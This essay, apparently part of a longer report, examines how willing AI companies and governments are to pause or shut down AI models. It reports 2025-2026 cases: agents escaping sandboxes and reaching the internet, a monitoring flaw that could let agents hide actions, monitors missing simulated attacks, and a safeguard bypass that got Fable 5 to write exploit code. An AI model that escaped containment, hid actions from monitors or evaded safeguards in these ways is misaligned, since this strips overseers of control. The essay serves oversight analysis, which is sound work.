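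Another pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until October 1. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training.

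The company later said this pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards.

These pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay after its own agents have attacked somebody or escaped, but weaker evidence of how it will respond to warnings that arrive before an incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of such a warning. The company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

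GPT-6.1 Astra is an even better example, because people other than the decision-makers raised the alarm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the model's rollout on September 28 over safety concerns voiced by its researchers. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Managers stopped the release despite an obvious commercial reason to ignore the researchers. But nobody outside the company had come to depend on the model, so halting it caused about as little disruption as it ever would.

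### Reversing the default

OpenAI also made pausing the default after certain security alerts, whereas a dangerous training run ordinarily continues until someone orders a stop. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

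This rule is close to a shutdown criterion with a deadline, which would let analysts count refusals. If OpenAI published every such alert and how its teams responded, analysts could calculate how often staff follow the rule. For example, if staff failed to clear 50 alerts in time and paused the activity in 47 of those cases, *w* would be 94 percent for this one kind of decision. That figure wouldn't measure how ministers or hospitals would act.

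The rule still depends on people doing what is expected of them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". With full automation, people could no longer refuse to carry out a shutdown for the dangers it covers, unless somebody can switch the automation off.

A company or government would also need to notice the danger before it could decide whether to shut a system down. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This implies that the monitoring in place at the time gave no such warning, so nobody was in a position to refuse a shutdown during that day. The failure was one of detection. Anthropic has also had trouble detecting attacks. It tested its monitors in ten trials against 40 simulated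 attacks designed for the purpose, and they missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, also found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

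### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

Anthropic promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. This is a problem for measuring refusals against criteria agreed beforehand, because the company the criterion would have bound was free to rewrite it.

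Nine months later, even without the pledge, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted better security around the model and better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably does what people intend. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

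The pledge was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. An analyst who gave the company a low refusal rate in 2025 because of the pledge, then raised the rate in March 2026 because the pledge was gone, would have been surprised by what happened in November.

It is hard to say how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But he concedes that the company's smaller-scale research, which continued, will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and that may set it back more than the delay itself. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety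 concerns* reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show that the delay caused the rise, but it gives no sign that shareholders objected to the delay.

Amodei (2026) also says, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". This is a good reason for a risk model to include *w*, but it doesn't make a refusal itself a loss of control, because Amodei treats willingness as one of the causes, along with careful training and the ability to look inside a model.

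Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to recognize this and then act on it. This fair complaint covers two forks of the event tree, since Anthropic might miss the danger, or might see it and find reasons to continue. The six-week delay that the company chose when nothing had gone wrong is only slight evidence about whether it would notice the danger or stop if it did.

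### Fable 5, a model the government stopped

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted organisations could use. Three days later, Anthropic received a government letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) identifies the sender as the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, although the government had not ordered a complete shutdown.

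Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit problem to eight other models, some much less capable, and all eight solved it. The company had an interest in that result. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

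Anthropic complied with the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5, but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass doesn't justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

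*Fable's return and fallout* calls this the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. That seems right for a worldwide suspension, but in 2023 Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

The case is a useful data point for *a*. Anthropic turned off a product with a huge number of users within about a day of receiving the letter, but the company cooperated and the model didn't resist.

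The case gives little reason for optimism about *w*, even though a government that favours rapid AI development stopped a leading American model within three days of its launch, despite the company's objections. Nobody could have retired the clerks or closed the order desks in three days, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. In the hospital example, the government would be cutting off a system that had no substitute.

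Politics may also have made this shutdown easier. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Who pulls the plug?* that a federal judge later found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic, and the firm doubts that the June order was simply neutral regulation. The order may still have had a genuine security motive. But if the quarrel did play a part, a government that readily shut down Fable 5 might be much slower to shut down a model from a company it liked, or one of its own.

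If Anthropic is right about the evidence, the shutdown was also unnecessary, but a wide metric would still count the government's readiness to order it as a sign of lower risk. This is the reverse of the problem with justified refusals. An agreed criterion for shutdowns would help here too, because the metric could then record whether the evidence had met it.

### GPT-4o, a model that users won back

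On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and others because they had built their work around it. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o because it had a newer product, then restored it about a day later when users objected. This wasn't a refused shutdown, since restoring the model didn't mean overruling a safety warning. But it shows that users don't have to depend on a system much to get its withdrawal reversed, because these users had already been given a more capable chatbot as a replacement. Patients who lost their medicine deliveries in a shutdown would have a much stronger argument for reversing it.

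Public pressure can also favour withdrawal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users complained and mocked it, and the company began rolling the update back within days.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Waiting until hardly anyone depends on a system is a sensible way to withdraw a product, but it is little help to a government whose regulator has called for an immediate shutdown.

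### Asking somebody else to order the stop

In a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the criticisms that followed, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work that AI companies could in theory stop themselves.

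A report summarised by Fudan University makes the usual argument that a developer that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. It proposes instead that the leading developers in several countries pause together, on the same conditions, with some way to verify that all of them have done so.

A narrow metric would count none of this, because each company can stop its own training at any time. A wide metric might count it as refusal, but that isn't quite right either if the companies sincerely want to stop and are waiting for one another. That case is closer to Gruetzemacher's society that can't collectively decide. The reasons can also be hard to separate. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which suggests both inability and unwillingness. An analyst would have to ask him whether he would still oppose a pause if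 every relevant country verifiably joined it, which thezvi has in effect already asked.

By the end of November, both companies were asking for outside limits. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to consider giving the government authority to block training or releases, and requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and would require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. A company that asks for a law is presumably more willing to stop than one that lobbies against it. But these laws would also bind its competitors, so asking for one requires much less sacrifice than stopping alone.

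On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a fifth company in a San Francisco court, hoping to halt the development and deployment of new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Much like the hospital regulator, the groups have noticed what they think is a danger and can only ask someone else to act.

President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though Swenson adds that he has expressed some openness to stronger rules. Trump has also said that people will "always have something to stop them". Axios objects that no single off switch exists, because a powerful system can run on many computers at once. Trump's remark is about whether people can stop AI, but it could also affect whether they choose to, since a leader who is sure a shutdown will work later has less reason to order one now. Even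 so, his administration issued the Fable 5 order, so a politician's general views on slowing AI are probably a weak guide to what the government will do about a particular model.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers largely settle who may act for the EU, but an analyst can't infer from them whether the Commission would act against a model that European hospitals relied on. Using them also wouldn't stop the model from running outside the EU.

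### Refusals that leave no record

Accident records mostly cover refusals to pause that ended badly, while company announcements overrepresent decisions to pause. Developers have a strong incentive to announce their pauses and to keep quiet about rejecting researchers' requests for them. If employees asked for 30 pauses in a year and managers agreed to six, the public would hear about the six pauses and none of the 24 refusals.

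Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have raised concerns about whether their most advanced internal models can be released safely. Some have questioned whether training even more capable models should continue until safety methods improve. Such concerns can succeed, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is unknown how many have failed. A researcher who raises a doubt also hasn't necessarily called for a pause.

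Somani and colleagues recommend giving AI developers' employees channels to report risks, legally protecting those who do, and considering mandatory reporting to governments. These measures are meant to improve preparedness in general, but they would also reveal some private refusals. Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could go further by logging each request for a pause when it is made. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to have them. According to thezvi, though, the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

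Exercises could supply some evidence about governments. Somani and colleagues want developers to practise their escalation procedures regularly. An exercise to estimate *w* would have to include ministers as well as engineers, and give them a working off switch, a credible warning and a list of hospitals that a shutdown would harm. If the players refused to shut the system down, the organisers could vary one thing at a time, such as the number of cancelled operations or whether there was a manual fallback, to find out what changed their minds. Because a drill can't reproduce the real stakes, the results would be more useful for comparing conditions than for setting the value of *w*.

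Outside forecasters could also estimate the chance of a failed shutdown, but a question about whether people will "lose control" of AI by some date doesn't distinguish between an operator who can't stop a system and one who isn't allowed to. A better question would describe a confirmed danger in a system that hospitals or banks depend on. Forecasters would then estimate separately the chance that the operator can't stop the system within 30 days and the chance that the operator could stop it but the government doesn't allow it.
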